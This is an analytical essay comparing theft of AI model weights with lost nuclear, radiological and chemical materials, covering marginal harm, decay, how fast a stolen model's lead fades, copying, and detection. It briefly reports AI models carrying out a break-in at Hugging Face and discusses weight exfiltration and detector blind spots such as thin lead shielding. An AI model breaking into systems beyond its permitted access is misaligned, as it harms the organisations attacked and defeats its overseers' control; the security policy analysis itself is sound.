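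The trial is the better evidence about what a novice can do in practice, because a good written plan does not give anyone the manual skill to follow it or to keep cell cultures clean. But it tested models that are now more than a year old, and today's are much stronger. It also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training, who may gain more from good advice. A stolen model would matter most to these people if its owner's filters had been their main obstacle to getting that advice.

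### What open-weight releases suggest

Developers have published the weights of hundreds of capable models since 2023. These releases are a rough natural experiment in what happens when many people have a model that nobody can recall. So far, people have used these models for a great deal of fraud, hacking and abusive imagery, but for no known mass-casualty attack. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise finds no widespread catastrophic misuse, but warns against treating that as evidence of safety while the models are improving so quickly.

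That warning is sensible, but the absence of a catastrophe is still some evidence. If a modest improvement in AI were enough to let ordinary criminals cause mass deaths, the models released in the past few years would probably have given them the chance. The evidence is much weaker for models that can do things no published model can.

Published models are also a biased sample, because developers can test a model first and withhold it if it looks too dangerous. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That version fell short of o3, which was available only as a hosted model, and added little to what other open-weight models could do in biology. A thief doesn't run such a test and may particularly want a model that failed it.

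*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are only several months behind the best private ones. But harm can take longer than that to appear. Good open-weight models had been available for well over a year before the NCSC saw a marked rise in attacks, which began soon after the release of Artex. Better and cheaper models probably contributed too, but the timing suggests that attackers also needed good software to direct the models. A first year without visible harm after a model leaks would therefore be weak evidence that the model is harmless.

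Artex also shows that withdrawing a system achieves little once people have copies. Its author removed the original in October 2026, but modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition remain available. In early November, researchers counted more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet.

Open-weight releases are an imperfect guide to the harm from theft because publication also helps defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models, it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. LRQA, a company that sells security services, reports that Hugging Face had been unable to use hosted models and could run GLM-5.2 without sending data outside the company. Theft gives defenders no such help if the thief keeps the model secret, so the mixed record of open-weight releases may make theft look safer than it is.

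### Is public release worse than theft by a state?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al.) argues that theft by a rival superpower is worrying, but that public release of weights capable of helping to make weapons of mass destruction "may pose a far greater threat", because terrorists could then get the model and are much more likely than states to use biological weapons. The paper proposes an international ban on publishing models as capable as an expert virologist.

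Whether public release of a model would be worse than theft by a state depends on how many of the people who download it are able and willing to use it for a mass-casualty attack. Suppose a state that steals the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such an attack with it, and that 100,000 people would download the model if it became public. If one in a million of them were able and willing to attack, the expected number of attackers would be 0.1, and public release would be about a thousand times worse than the theft. If the fraction were one in a billion, the two risks would be about equal. These numbers are invented, and no one knows the true fraction.

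The argument is strongest for biological weapons, because a powerful state already has trained biologists and would gain little from a stolen model, while a small group might gain much more. But this assumes that the model can supply what the group lacks. o3 outscored most virologists on a written test, and open-weight models have probably passed it in general ability by now. If such a score is enough to count a model as an expert virologist, developers may already have crossed the proposed line without an attack following. A ban based on practical help would need a better test before anyone could enforce it.

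The comparison also leaves out other things a state could do with a stolen model, such as surveillance, espionage and faster weapons research. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model could be especially valuable to a country that is behind in AI, because it might speed up the country's own research. The two outcomes are also not entirely separate, because a state that steals a model can lose it in turn through a careless contractor or a disgruntled engineer.

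Hendrycks and his co-authors would settle for security that stops terrorists and ideological insiders. They do not recommend trying to keep out every superpower, which they think would take years, slow American companies down and drive away foreign researchers. This makes sense if they have ranked the dangers correctly, but a developer worried about superpowers as well as terrorists and insiders could reasonably want to do more.

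### How far do the reassuring arguments go?

Banerjee doubts that a thief could make much money from a stolen model. The original developer has more chips and could serve the same model more cheaply, so a public service based on the stolen copy would probably lose money. A foreign government might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but Banerjee doubts it would if free models are only a couple of months behind.

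These are good reasons to expect less theft for profit, but weaker reasons to expect little harm from a theft that does happen, because someone planning an attack does not need to compete with OpenAI on price. Hardware costs limit how often a thief can use the model, which matters a lot for mass hacking. They protect much less against a single biological attack, since a few weeks' use of one server might provide all the advice the attacker wants.

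A state would also have good reasons to keep its theft secret. If it published the model or offered it to customers, the developer might recognise it, which could cause serious diplomatic damage. Secrecy would limit the number of users and make a terrorist attack with the model less likely. Yet in all three known leaks of complete private weights, the files ended up on public websites. This record is biased because it omits successful secret thefts, but it shows that some people who obtain a model want to share it.

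The marginal harm argument is the most persuasive of the three when a free model can do nearly the same work as the stolen one. The hackers the NCSC described have cheap models that work well enough, so a stolen model of similar quality would make little difference. The argument is weaker when the stolen model is more capable, and the skills in which models differ most may be the most important ones. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, was competitive with leading American models on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities.

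That gap could matter to a thief who steals the best model available. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the test contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in. Good basic security might not stop an attacker who could do that against real targets.

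Small additions can also accumulate. If ten successive leaks or releases each made attackers 5% more effective, attackers would end up 63% more effective, even though every developer could say that its own model had changed little. The marginal harm of the latest model is the right figure for judging one theft, but a poor guide to how much danger a long series of thefts has created.

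## Does a stolen model become less dangerous with time?

A stolen AI model loses much of its value to the thief within months because other people catch up, but it keeps every ability it had when it was stolen. Some lost nuclear and chemical materials weaken on their own, though fewer than people usually assume when comparing them with AI.

### What radioactive decay does

Every radioactive substance follows the same law:

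*Share remaining = (1/2)^(time ÷ half-life)*

Actinium-225, which doctors use against cancer, has a half-life of about ten days, so after a hundred days, or ten half-lives, only about a thousandth of it remains.

On 1 October 2026, robbers in São Paulo stopped a van that was taking actinium-225 from the airport to a cancer hospital. They wanted the van for its parts and released the driver unhurt, according to Crítica's *Polícia recupera carga radioativa usada contra câncer em SP* (2026). Petronotícias' *MATERIAL RADIOATIVO ROUBADO QUINTA-FEIRA PASSADA EM SÃO PAULO FINALMENTE FOI ENCONTRADO* adds that they removed the package's tracker. The Brazilian regulator considered the risk to the public low because the amount was small and actinium's alpha radiation barely penetrates anything, but it warned people not to open the package or swallow the contents. Police found the package intact on a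 vacant lot four days after the theft, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Finds Stolen Radioactive Material After 4 Days* (2026).

About a quarter of the actinium had decayed by then, so decay contributed little to the good outcome. It would have mattered more if the package had stayed lost, because only a thousandth of the actinium would have been left by early January. Few other lost materials decay anywhere near as fast:

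| Material | Half-life | Left after 1 year | Left after 10 years | Left after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actinium-225 | 10 days | Almost none | None | None |
| Cobalt-60 | 5.3 years | 88% | 27% | 0.5% |
| Tritium | 12.3 years | 95% | 57% | 11% |
| Caesium-137 | 30 years | 98% | 79% | 40% |
| Plutonium-239 | 24,000 years | Almost all | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| Uranium-235 | 700 million years | Almost all | Almost all | Almost all |

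About 40% of the caesium that contaminated Goiânia in 1987 still exists in 2026. Investigators never accounted for 7 terabecquerels of the original caesium, and up to 3 of those remain.

A radioactive source a thousand times too strong to be safe takes ten half-lives to become safe. That is about 100 days for actinium-225, 53 years for cobalt-60 and 300 years for caesium-137. Plutonium-239 would take 240,000 years to weaken as much.

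### Old warheads and old chemical agents

Many modern warheads age much faster than their plutonium because they also contain a few grams of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. When the warhead detonates, the tritium fuses with another form of hydrogen and releases neutrons, which split more of the plutonium and make the explosion much larger. About 5.5% of the tritium decays each year into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons and so weakens the explosion further. The owners replace the tritium every few years, but a thief could hardly do that.

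In 1997 Alexander Lebed, who had briefly run Russia's Security Council, said that Russia could not account for dozens of portable nuclear bombs. Russian officials denied it, and nobody has found one. If the bombs existed, used tritium and have not been maintained since 1991, about 14% of that tritium would be left now. They might explode weakly or not at all, though their fissile material would hardly have changed.

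How quickly sarin degrades depends on how pure it is, because water and leftover acid break it down. Much of Iraq's old sarin spoiled quickly because it was impure. American factories made purer sarin and added stabilisers. The last chemical weapon that the United States destroyed, in 2023, was a sarin rocket from the 1960s, and workers still had to handle it as a lethal weapon.

Sulfur mustard breaks down quickly once it dissolves in water, but very little of it dissolves. It is solid at the temperatures on the floor of the Baltic, and the reaction at its surface leaves a tough crust that protects the mustard inside. Lumps that have been in the sea for eighty years can still burn fishermen.

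Decay has clearly made some lost materials safer, namely short-lived medical isotopes, cobalt sources that nobody opened for decades, and badly made sarin. It would also reduce the yield of a lost modern warhead. It has barely affected bomb material or the mustard agent on the seabed, and caesium decays too slowly to protect anyone who finds a source within a few years of its loss.

### How quickly a stolen model loses its lead

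A model file does not decay, but its lead over models that anyone can download shrinks over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

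The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If open-weight models improve at the same pace, a simple division gives the time they need to catch up with a stolen model:

*Months of lead = lead in points ÷ points gained per month = 8 ÷ (14 ÷ 12) ≈ 7*

This is longer than the four months Epoch AI measured. One likely reason is that scores rise in jumps. The first closed model to pass a given score usually overshoots it, so counting back to that model's release gives a shorter estimate of the lag than a smooth trend would.

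Other measurements range from three to ten months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index and found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, and its lag has grown by a day every day since. A thief's lead can therefore last for months and then end the day someone publishes a better model.

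Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking. Lee and Barry estimate the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by comparing scores on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

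*How far behind are open models?* finds that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. The larger figure is probably the better guide to how long a thief would keep an advantage over users of open-weight models on unfamiliar problems.

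The lead would also last longer if the thief took a model that its developer had not released. All these estimates start from the day a closed model became available to the public, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, scored 165 on the cybersecurity index in April 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. Someone who had copied the Mythos weights in April would therefore have had a model that no freely available one matched for at least six months. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests, so the 5-point gap is not very precise.

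A server making 17 break-in attempts a day, as in the earlier example, would make about 3,100 in the six months before free models caught up.

A stolen model's lead over published models also shrinks only while other developers keep publishing their weights. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a ban on publishing models with expert-level skill in virology. If governments adopted it, a stolen model with that skill would stay rare for longer. The ban might still be worthwhile, but it would make theft more rewarding, so security would matter more.

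### The ability stays after the lead has gone

If someone had stolen GPT-4 when OpenAI released it in March 2023, they would now have a model that scores 126 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.6, which anyone has been able to download since April 2026, scores about 152. Nobody would pay much for the stolen model now, but it would still write fraudulent emails as well as it did in 2023, and the existence of better models would not make the recipients any safer.

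Free models reduce the harm the theft adds only by giving everyone else the same ability. In the earlier hacking example, once free models match the stolen model's 1.5% success rate, the theft adds no further harm, but every hacker now succeeds more often and the number of victims rises.

Radioactive decay is different because it reduces the danger to anyone who finds the source. The cobalt in a forgotten radiotherapy machine decays without anyone else acquiring a fresh source.

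### Falling costs let more people in

The cost of getting a given ability from AI is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did it for 0.04 cents a question.

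The price of reaching a given test score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from MIT, gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Someone doing a long, messy job must also pay for failed attempts and for checking the results, and those costs may fall more slowly. Prices may also be artificially low because investors are covering AI companies' losses.

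Even the lower estimates would make a large difference to who can afford an attack. Renting a server for the trillion-weight model in the earlier example would cost about $17,500 a month, which an organised gang can afford. If the cost of the same ability fell 13-fold a year, it would be about $1,350 a month after one year and about $100 after two. If it fell 5-fold a year, it would be $700 a month after two years. A teenager might be able to afford either price after two years.

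Most of this saving comes from developers training smaller models that do the work of larger ones, and a thief who keeps running the old model misses out on it. Roodman and Bye say that the price of AI is falling six times faster than the price of computing, which implies that computing gets only about 1.5 times cheaper each year. At that rate, the stolen model would still cost about $7,400 a month to run after two years, though better software would reduce this somewhat. A sensible criminal would have switched to a cheaper model by then.

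Some of the cheapest models are available only through hosted access, but cheap models that people can run privately are not far behind. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, so an attacker who is willing to wait may never need to steal a model.

### Patches, defences and out-of-date knowledge

The best reason to expect a stolen model to become less dangerous is that defenders can fix the flaws it would exploit. The model's skill stays the same after the theft, while defenders can use newer models to search the same software. As costs fall, a small company that could not afford an expert review may be able to afford an AI one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported a jump in disclosed software flaws after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, and disclosure usually leads to a fix.

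The fixing of flaws that a stolen model could find resembles decay, except that programmers keep writing new ones. As an invented example, suppose the model could find 1,000 flaws in a large collection of software, defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, and new code adds 10 a month. The number would fall to about 350 after a year, but it would never drop below 100, where fixes and new flaws balance. Any steady supply of new flaws would create a similar minimum above zero.

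Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can compare the versions before and after a repair to find the flaw. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 did this with fixes that had not yet reached users. It produced working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have to get the update onto people's machines before attackers can exploit the flaw it reveals, and models keep shortening the time available.

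Many owners also install updates late or never. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a fix for the most important flaw a month earlier, but in May the WannaCry malware used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers worldwide. A hospital scanner or factory controller that nobody updates would be as vulnerable to an old model as to a new one.

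A model's knowledge goes out of date too, because its training data stops at a certain point and doesn't cover software released later or a bank's new login page. This is a weak protection, since the holder can connect the model to a search engine or paste in the new manual. With better software to direct it, an old model may do more than it could when the thief took it.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that an AI system is only as valuable as its performance. This is right for uses in which someone has to beat a rival, such as selling AI services or winning a race in AI research. Other uses only require the model to be good enough, so a model that could do them last year can still do them now.

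| Use of a stolen model | What changes with time | Does the danger fade? |
|---|---|---|
| Competing with AI developers | Rivals release better models | Yes, within months |
| Hacking well-maintained software | Defenders find and fix flaws | Largely, though new flaws appear |
| Hacking neglected equipment | Owners eventually replace it | Slowly |
| Fraud | Banks and email services improve their checks | Partly, since people remain easy to deceive |
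| Sexual images of real people | Websites get better at removing them | Hardly at all |
| Surveillance by a government | Citizens may adopt better encryption | Hardly at all |
| Help with a biological or chemical weapon | Better screening, vaccines and treatments | Slowly |

Biological and chemical weapons are the most worrying uses on this list, because a software update can't fix the human body's vulnerability to them. Sarin affects nerves today as it did in 1995, and accurate advice on making it would not go out of date. Vaccines can reduce the danger from a known virus, but they take months to develop and longer to reach most people, and a new virus might need a different one. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests, which would hinder an attacker regardless of the model's age. Until such defences are widespread, a model that could give a small group decisive help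 with a biological weapon would be about as dangerous five years after its theft as on the first day.

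## What changes when the lost thing can be copied?

A kilogram of uranium can be in only one place at a time. If police recover it, the thief no longer has it, and the owner's records can balance again. Someone who copies a file leaves the original with its owner, and recovering that copy does not remove any other copies.

Two hypothetical cases show the difference. In the first, a thief steals 5 kilograms of uranium from a plant that holds 100, and police recover it in two raids.

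| Uranium | Owner has | Thief has | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 100 kg | 0 kg | 100 kg |
| After the theft | 95 kg | 5 kg | 100 kg |
| After the first raid | 98 kg | 2 kg | 100 kg |
| After the second raid | 100 kg | 0 kg | 100 kg |

The total stays the same, so after the first raid the police know that 2 kilograms are still missing. Nuclear plants use the same principle to calculate material unaccounted for, though measurement errors make the result less precise.

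In the second ledger, a thief copies a model's weights, makes a backup and sells another copy. Police then seize the thief's computer but not the backup.

| Model weights | Owner has | Others have | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 1 copy | 0 copies | 1 copy |
| After the theft | 1 copy | 1 copy | 2 copies |
| After the backup and the sale | 1 copy | 3 copies | 4 copies |
| After the raid | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies |

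The owner of a stolen AI model may not know about the theft, because it can see only its own copy, which doesn't change. There is also no fixed total from which to subtract recovered copies, so the police cannot tell how many stolen copies remain.

### Klaus Fuchs and the plutonium bomb

Governments lost nuclear secrets in this way long before anyone stole an AI model. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British bomb programme, worked at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946. He told the Soviet Union how the plutonium bomb worked, including how explosives could squeeze the plutonium until it detonated. He called this "the worst I have done" in a confession he signed in January 1950, printed in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*.

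Fuchs passed on information from Los Alamos, so nothing went missing that could have exposed him. According to *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015), security staff there listened to phone calls and read mail but caught none of the laboratory's spies. The British arrested Fuchs in 1950 after a tip from the Americans, but Soviet scientists still had the information he had given them.

Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had worked on reactors in Canada, fled to the Soviet bloc in September 1950. Investigators did not know whether he had been a spy. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report for the US Congress, assumed that the Soviet Union now knew everything he knew. An AI developer that finds an intruder could have copied its weights has similarly good reason to assume they were copied.

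The committee estimated that Fuchs, Pontecorvo and two others had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives a common estimate of one to two years saved by Soviet spying as a whole. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. *Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1995), which summarises a history by David Holloway, says the country could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spies. These estimates are fairly close, but Wellerstein thinks the time saved is very hard to measure because Soviet scientists also repeated the American work themselves.

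Fuchs could not give the Soviet Union any bomb material. By Ord's figures, the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, spent about 60% of its money on the Oak Ridge uranium enrichment complex, another 20% on the Hanford plutonium plant and only 4% on Los Alamos. The Soviet Union had to build its own plants, and the CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on its bomb. Ordinary uranium was scarce too. The head of the Soviet programme said that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year. All the spying together is usually credited with saving one or two years.

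Good information can still make the expensive part cheaper. The Americans had built three enrichment plants, each using a different process, because they did not know which would work best. Fuchs had worked on the process that proved far superior, so he could spare the Soviet Union some costly mistakes.

### The bomb designs on the Tinners' computers

The Pakistani nuclear engineer A. Q. Khan ran a smuggling network that supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea with equipment for enriching uranium. In late 2001 or early 2002 it also gave Libya documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon.

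Libya could do little with them. The IAEA reported in 2008 that Libya had begun trying to build centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in the early 1980s, but did not get one to work until about 2000. It ordered 10,000 of a better type but never received the rotating parts. When Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, it had produced no enriched uranium, and the IAEA concluded that the country could not have made the components of a weapon.

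Investigators sealed Libya's bomb documents and moved them to Washington. But much of the network's sensitive information was electronic, which the IAEA said made it easier to use and spread. The Independent quoted an IAEA official as saying, "The genie is out of the bottle." The official added that the electronic design was incomplete but would be very useful to anyone with a bomb project.

Swiss investigators found more designs on computers they seized in 2004 from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, who had supplied the network with parts and expertise. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that these designs were for smaller and more advanced weapons than the one in Libya's documents. A senior IAEA official told Albright that other people were bound to have received the designs.

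In November 2007 the Swiss government secretly ordered officials to destroy everything they had seized from the Tinners, including all copies, by the end of the year. Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case* puts the total at about 500 gigabytes, in 900,000 files on more than 80 drives. It says the government acted under pressure from the United States, which wanted to hide the family's work for the CIA. The Swiss president announced the destruction in May 2008. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* noted that the advanced design might already have reached Khan's associates or customers.

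That December a prosecutor found another copy in his own office's archive, according to the *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010) of the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen der eidgenössischen Räte, the Swiss parliament's oversight committees. The copy filled 39 binders and included instructions for building nuclear weapons. In 2006 the police had copied their report for themselves and asked the prosecutors whether they wanted a set too. The prosecutors put theirs in the archive to save space and forgot about it. Swiss courts had also received copies during appeals, and foreign governments and the IAEA held material that the order did not cover. Albright and Rietz add that the secrecy of the order made it harder to search the government's offices.

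The Swiss government failed to find every copy in its own buildings, so it had little hope of finding any that the Tinners had sold or hidden. The Tinners pleaded guilty in 2012 to helping Libya's weapons programme, and Albright and Rietz reported suspicions that the family still had some of the designs. Destroying the files removed one place where someone could steal them, but it also weakened the prosecution. The government was more careful with the rediscovered binders. Swissinfo reports that the government gave prosecutors a version with filler text replacing the most sensitive passages, and put off destroying the copies until the case was over.

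The binders held only 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, which anyone could photograph with a phone. A complete AI model with a trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, would take up about 500 gigabytes, as much as everything the Swiss destroyed. It would take longer to steal than the pages, but it would still fit on a wallet-sized drive.

There is no public evidence that anyone has built a weapon from the Tinner designs. But North Korea has since tested several bombs, and outsiders cannot tell which drawings its engineers used. The designs would have been far more useful there than in Libya because North Korea had its own fissile material.

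### What could play the part of fissile material?

Fuchs and Khan mainly passed on instructions. Stolen weights are more like finished bomb material, because the developer has already paid for the training.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying would be less important to AI if the "scaling hypothesis" is true, meaning that models improve mainly because developers train them with more computing and data. A rival who stole an idea would still need a huge number of chips to exploit it. But stealing weights would matter more, because the more computing a developer put into training, the more the thief saves.

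The thief still needs chips to run the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares these chips to uranium, but unlike a bomb-maker with only half the uranium a bomb requires, a thief with half as many servers can usually still get about half as much work done. A shortage of computing power therefore limits large operations much more than small ones. At the earlier example's rate of 1,000 tokens a second per server, a government that wanted a 100-token assessment of each of 100 million messages a day would need about 116 servers, costing roughly $2 million a month to rent. A small group that wanted 10 million tokens of advice on a weapon could get them from one server in under three hours.

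Even that limit weakens as models need less hardware. A thief could use the stolen model's answers to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation, and the owner could not stop this by closing an account. A model with 50 billion weights, at half a byte each, takes up 25 gigabytes and fits on a high-end gaming card, so its user would not need smuggled data-centre chips. The smaller model would be less capable than the original, and the thief would temporarily need more computing power to train it.

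Fissile material has also become easier to make. Ord says that centrifuges, which engineers got to work properly only after the war, were about 50 times as efficient as other methods of enriching uranium. Khan was selling these centrifuges. But a bomb-maker still needs kilograms of enriched uranium, because physics sets a minimum. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI that is close to the amount of hardware it needs today. At the rate Epoch AI measured, the cost of a given AI ability would fall 50-fold in about eighteen months.

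A shortage of skilled people constrains someone who steals a model less than a shortage of chips does. Libya had pre-assembled centrifuges in 1997 and still took about three years to test one successfully. Running a stolen model takes much less skill, and one expert can do the hard part for everybody. After Georgi Gerganov published his software for running LLaMA on a laptop, its users did not need his expertise. A shortage of engineers is a more serious constraint for a thief who wants to run a very large model across many machines or train a better successor.

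A developer can withhold future updates too. This mainly hurts a thief who wants to compete with the developer, because a model keeps its abilities without updates, unlike a warhead without fresh tritium. As long as other companies publish good models for free, the thief can also switch to one of those.

### Why a stolen password is easier to deal with

A password works only because a server compares it with a stored record, so a stolen password becomes useless once the owner changes that record. Stolen weights do not depend on anything the owner controls. The thief's copy will still run even if the developer retrains or deletes its own model.

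Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to make 17 break-in attempts a day with a hosted model, and the owner changes the password after ten days. The intruder will have made 170 attempts. At the same rate, someone with the weights could make more than 6,000 in the first year and continue after that.

Changing a password does not protect anything the intruder has already copied, as the customers of Fireworks AI found in 2026. If the password opened the store where the weights were kept, the owner could have stopped the loss before the intruder copied them, but not afterwards. Changing an encryption key also does not help once a thief has both the encrypted file and the old key.

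### Is secrecy worthwhile if ideas leak anyway?

Ord argues that even with security as tight as it was at Los Alamos, AI developers' key ideas would leak about two months to two years after a breakthrough. Rivals would then be close behind, so a leading developer could not count on having time to make its AI safe at the last moment. He concludes that safety research has to happen alongside work on more powerful models.

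Ord's evidence for fast leaks is good. British scientists summarised their bomb research in July 1941, and the Soviet Union had a summary of their report by September. But one of the most important ideas took nearly three years to leak. American scientists realised in May 1940 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, and by Ord's account the Soviet Union learned this from spies in March 1943. Ord also concedes that the Soviet Union was unusually good at spying, partly because many Western scientists and students sympathised with communism. He suggests that a belief in open technology could similarly motivate leakers in AI.

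A rival still needs time to catch up after a leak. The Soviet Union had excellent spies but tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, largely because it had to produce the plutonium. An AI company that already had enough chips might use a stolen idea within months, so Ord's warning may be more serious for AI than the nuclear history suggests.

Weights should be easier to keep secret than ideas. Fuchs could remember the principle of the plutonium bomb, but nobody can memorise a trillion numbers, and rivals who make the same discovery independently will not end up with the same weights. Ord's range is therefore a poor forecast of how soon someone will steal a particular model.

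Delay can be valuable even if a leak is certain. Wellerstein attributes this view to generals such as Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. They thought secrecy would make it slower and more expensive for other countries to build the bomb, though they did not expect it to stop them forever. For AI, suppose free models take seven months to match a new private one. If good security delays a theft by four months, the thief's lead over people using free models shrinks from seven months to three. Defenders also get four more months to fix software flaws before the thief can use the model to look for them. The delay is worth less for a model that could help with a biological weapon, unless someone uses the time to improve DNA screening or vaccines.

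Hatz cites research by Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that secrecy can damage decision-making inside organisations and the trust rivals need to cooperate. Trying to hide information can also draw attention to it. In August 1945 the US government published an official account of the bomb project that accidentally mentioned reactor poisoning, a problem that can shut a reactor down. Officials cut the sentence from the next edition. Ord recounts that the Soviets compared the two versions line by line, noticed the omission and realised that the problem was important.

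## Can a stolen model be detected or traced?

A stolen model leaves only indirect evidence, and the amount depends on whether the thief is copying, storing or running it, or offering it to others. Nuclear and chemical materials produce more direct signals, but some of the most dangerous materials produce only faint ones.

### What radiation and chemical detectors can find

A portal monitor is a pair of panels that lorries drive between. The panels count gamma rays and usually neutrons too, and an alarm sounds if the count rises well above the natural background. The strength of a material's signal depends first on how often its atoms decay:

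*Decays per second = number of atoms × 0.693 ÷ half-life in seconds*

The caesium capsule in Goiânia produced about 51 trillion decays a second. A significant quantity of uranium-235 (25 kilograms) produces about 2 billion, or 25,000 times fewer. Uranium's long half-life keeps it usable for millions of years but also makes it hard to detect.

Uranium's gamma rays are also easier to block:

| Material | Main gamma-ray energy | Share that passes through 3 mm of lead |
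|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | 1,170 and 1,330 keV | About 80% |
| Caesium-137 | 662 keV | About 70% |
| Uranium-235 | 186 keV | About 2% |

A thief would need many centimetres of lead to hide a strong caesium or cobalt source, but a thin sheet hides most of uranium's signal. Plutonium is easier to find than uranium because it emits far more neutrons, which pass through lead easily.

In two tests at American ports, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, helped ABC News ship a piece of depleted uranium the size of a drinks can through customs, according to Physics Today's *Detectors could miss bomb grade uranium at ports group warns*. Customs officials insisted that their monitors would have caught highly enriched uranium, but the NRDC calculated that the same amount, thinly wrapped in lead in the middle of a container, would give an equally faint signal. Scientific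 American's *Detecting Nuclear Smuggling* also concludes that the port monitors cannot reliably detect highly enriched uranium.

More sensitive monitors would cause more false alarms, since cat litter and ceramic tiles are slightly radioactive too. *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, a US government audit from 2006, put traffic at about 64,000 containers a day. If 1% of them set off a false alarm, officers would have to investigate 640 a day.

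Inspectors can also take a radiograph, an image like a medical X-ray. The Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* explains that bomb material shows up brightly on a radiograph because it is so dense. Lead does too, so shielding that hides the material from the portal monitor may itself look suspicious, though a container full of machinery also holds plenty of dense metal.

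Chemical detectors have to be much closer. A typical hand-held device draws in air, gives the molecules an electric charge and measures how quickly they drift through a tube. Soldiers also use paper that changes colour when a droplet of agent touches it. Neither works on a sealed shell, because no agent reaches the detector. To check a sealed shell, specialists can fire neutrons through the casing and look for the gamma rays that chlorine, phosphorus or sulfur gives off. This identifies the contents of a shell that someone has found, but specialists cannot use it to search a field for one.

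### Tracing a seized sample

Nuclear forensics tries to work out where seized material came from. The mix of isotopes shows how a plant enriched the uranium and whether it has been in a reactor, while impurities can point to a particular ore or process. Analysts can also estimate when a plant last purified the uranium, because uranium-234 slowly turns into thorium-230:

*Age in years ≈ (thorium-230 atoms ÷ uranium-234 atoms) × 354,000*

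A sample with 56 thorium-230 atoms per million uranium-234 atoms was purified about 20 years ago, provided that the purification removed all the thorium.

American scientists used such methods on the uranium that Bulgarian police found in 1999, which resembled uranium seized later in Paris and Moldova. They dated its last purification to 1993, and the packaging pointed to eastern Europe. Nobody has publicly named the plant. To identify it, investigators need a matching sample or record from the plant, which its government may refuse to share. The owner of a stolen AI model has an advantage because it still has the original.

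### While someone copies the model

The time it takes to send a file depends on its size and the speed of the line:

*Seconds = bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second*

| File | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 gigabytes, a small model | 33 minutes | 3 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 235 gigabytes, the four LLaMA models | 5 hours | 31 minutes | 3 minutes |
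| 1 terabyte, a trillion weights at one byte each | 22 hours | 2 hours | 13 minutes |

Compressing the file shortens these times.

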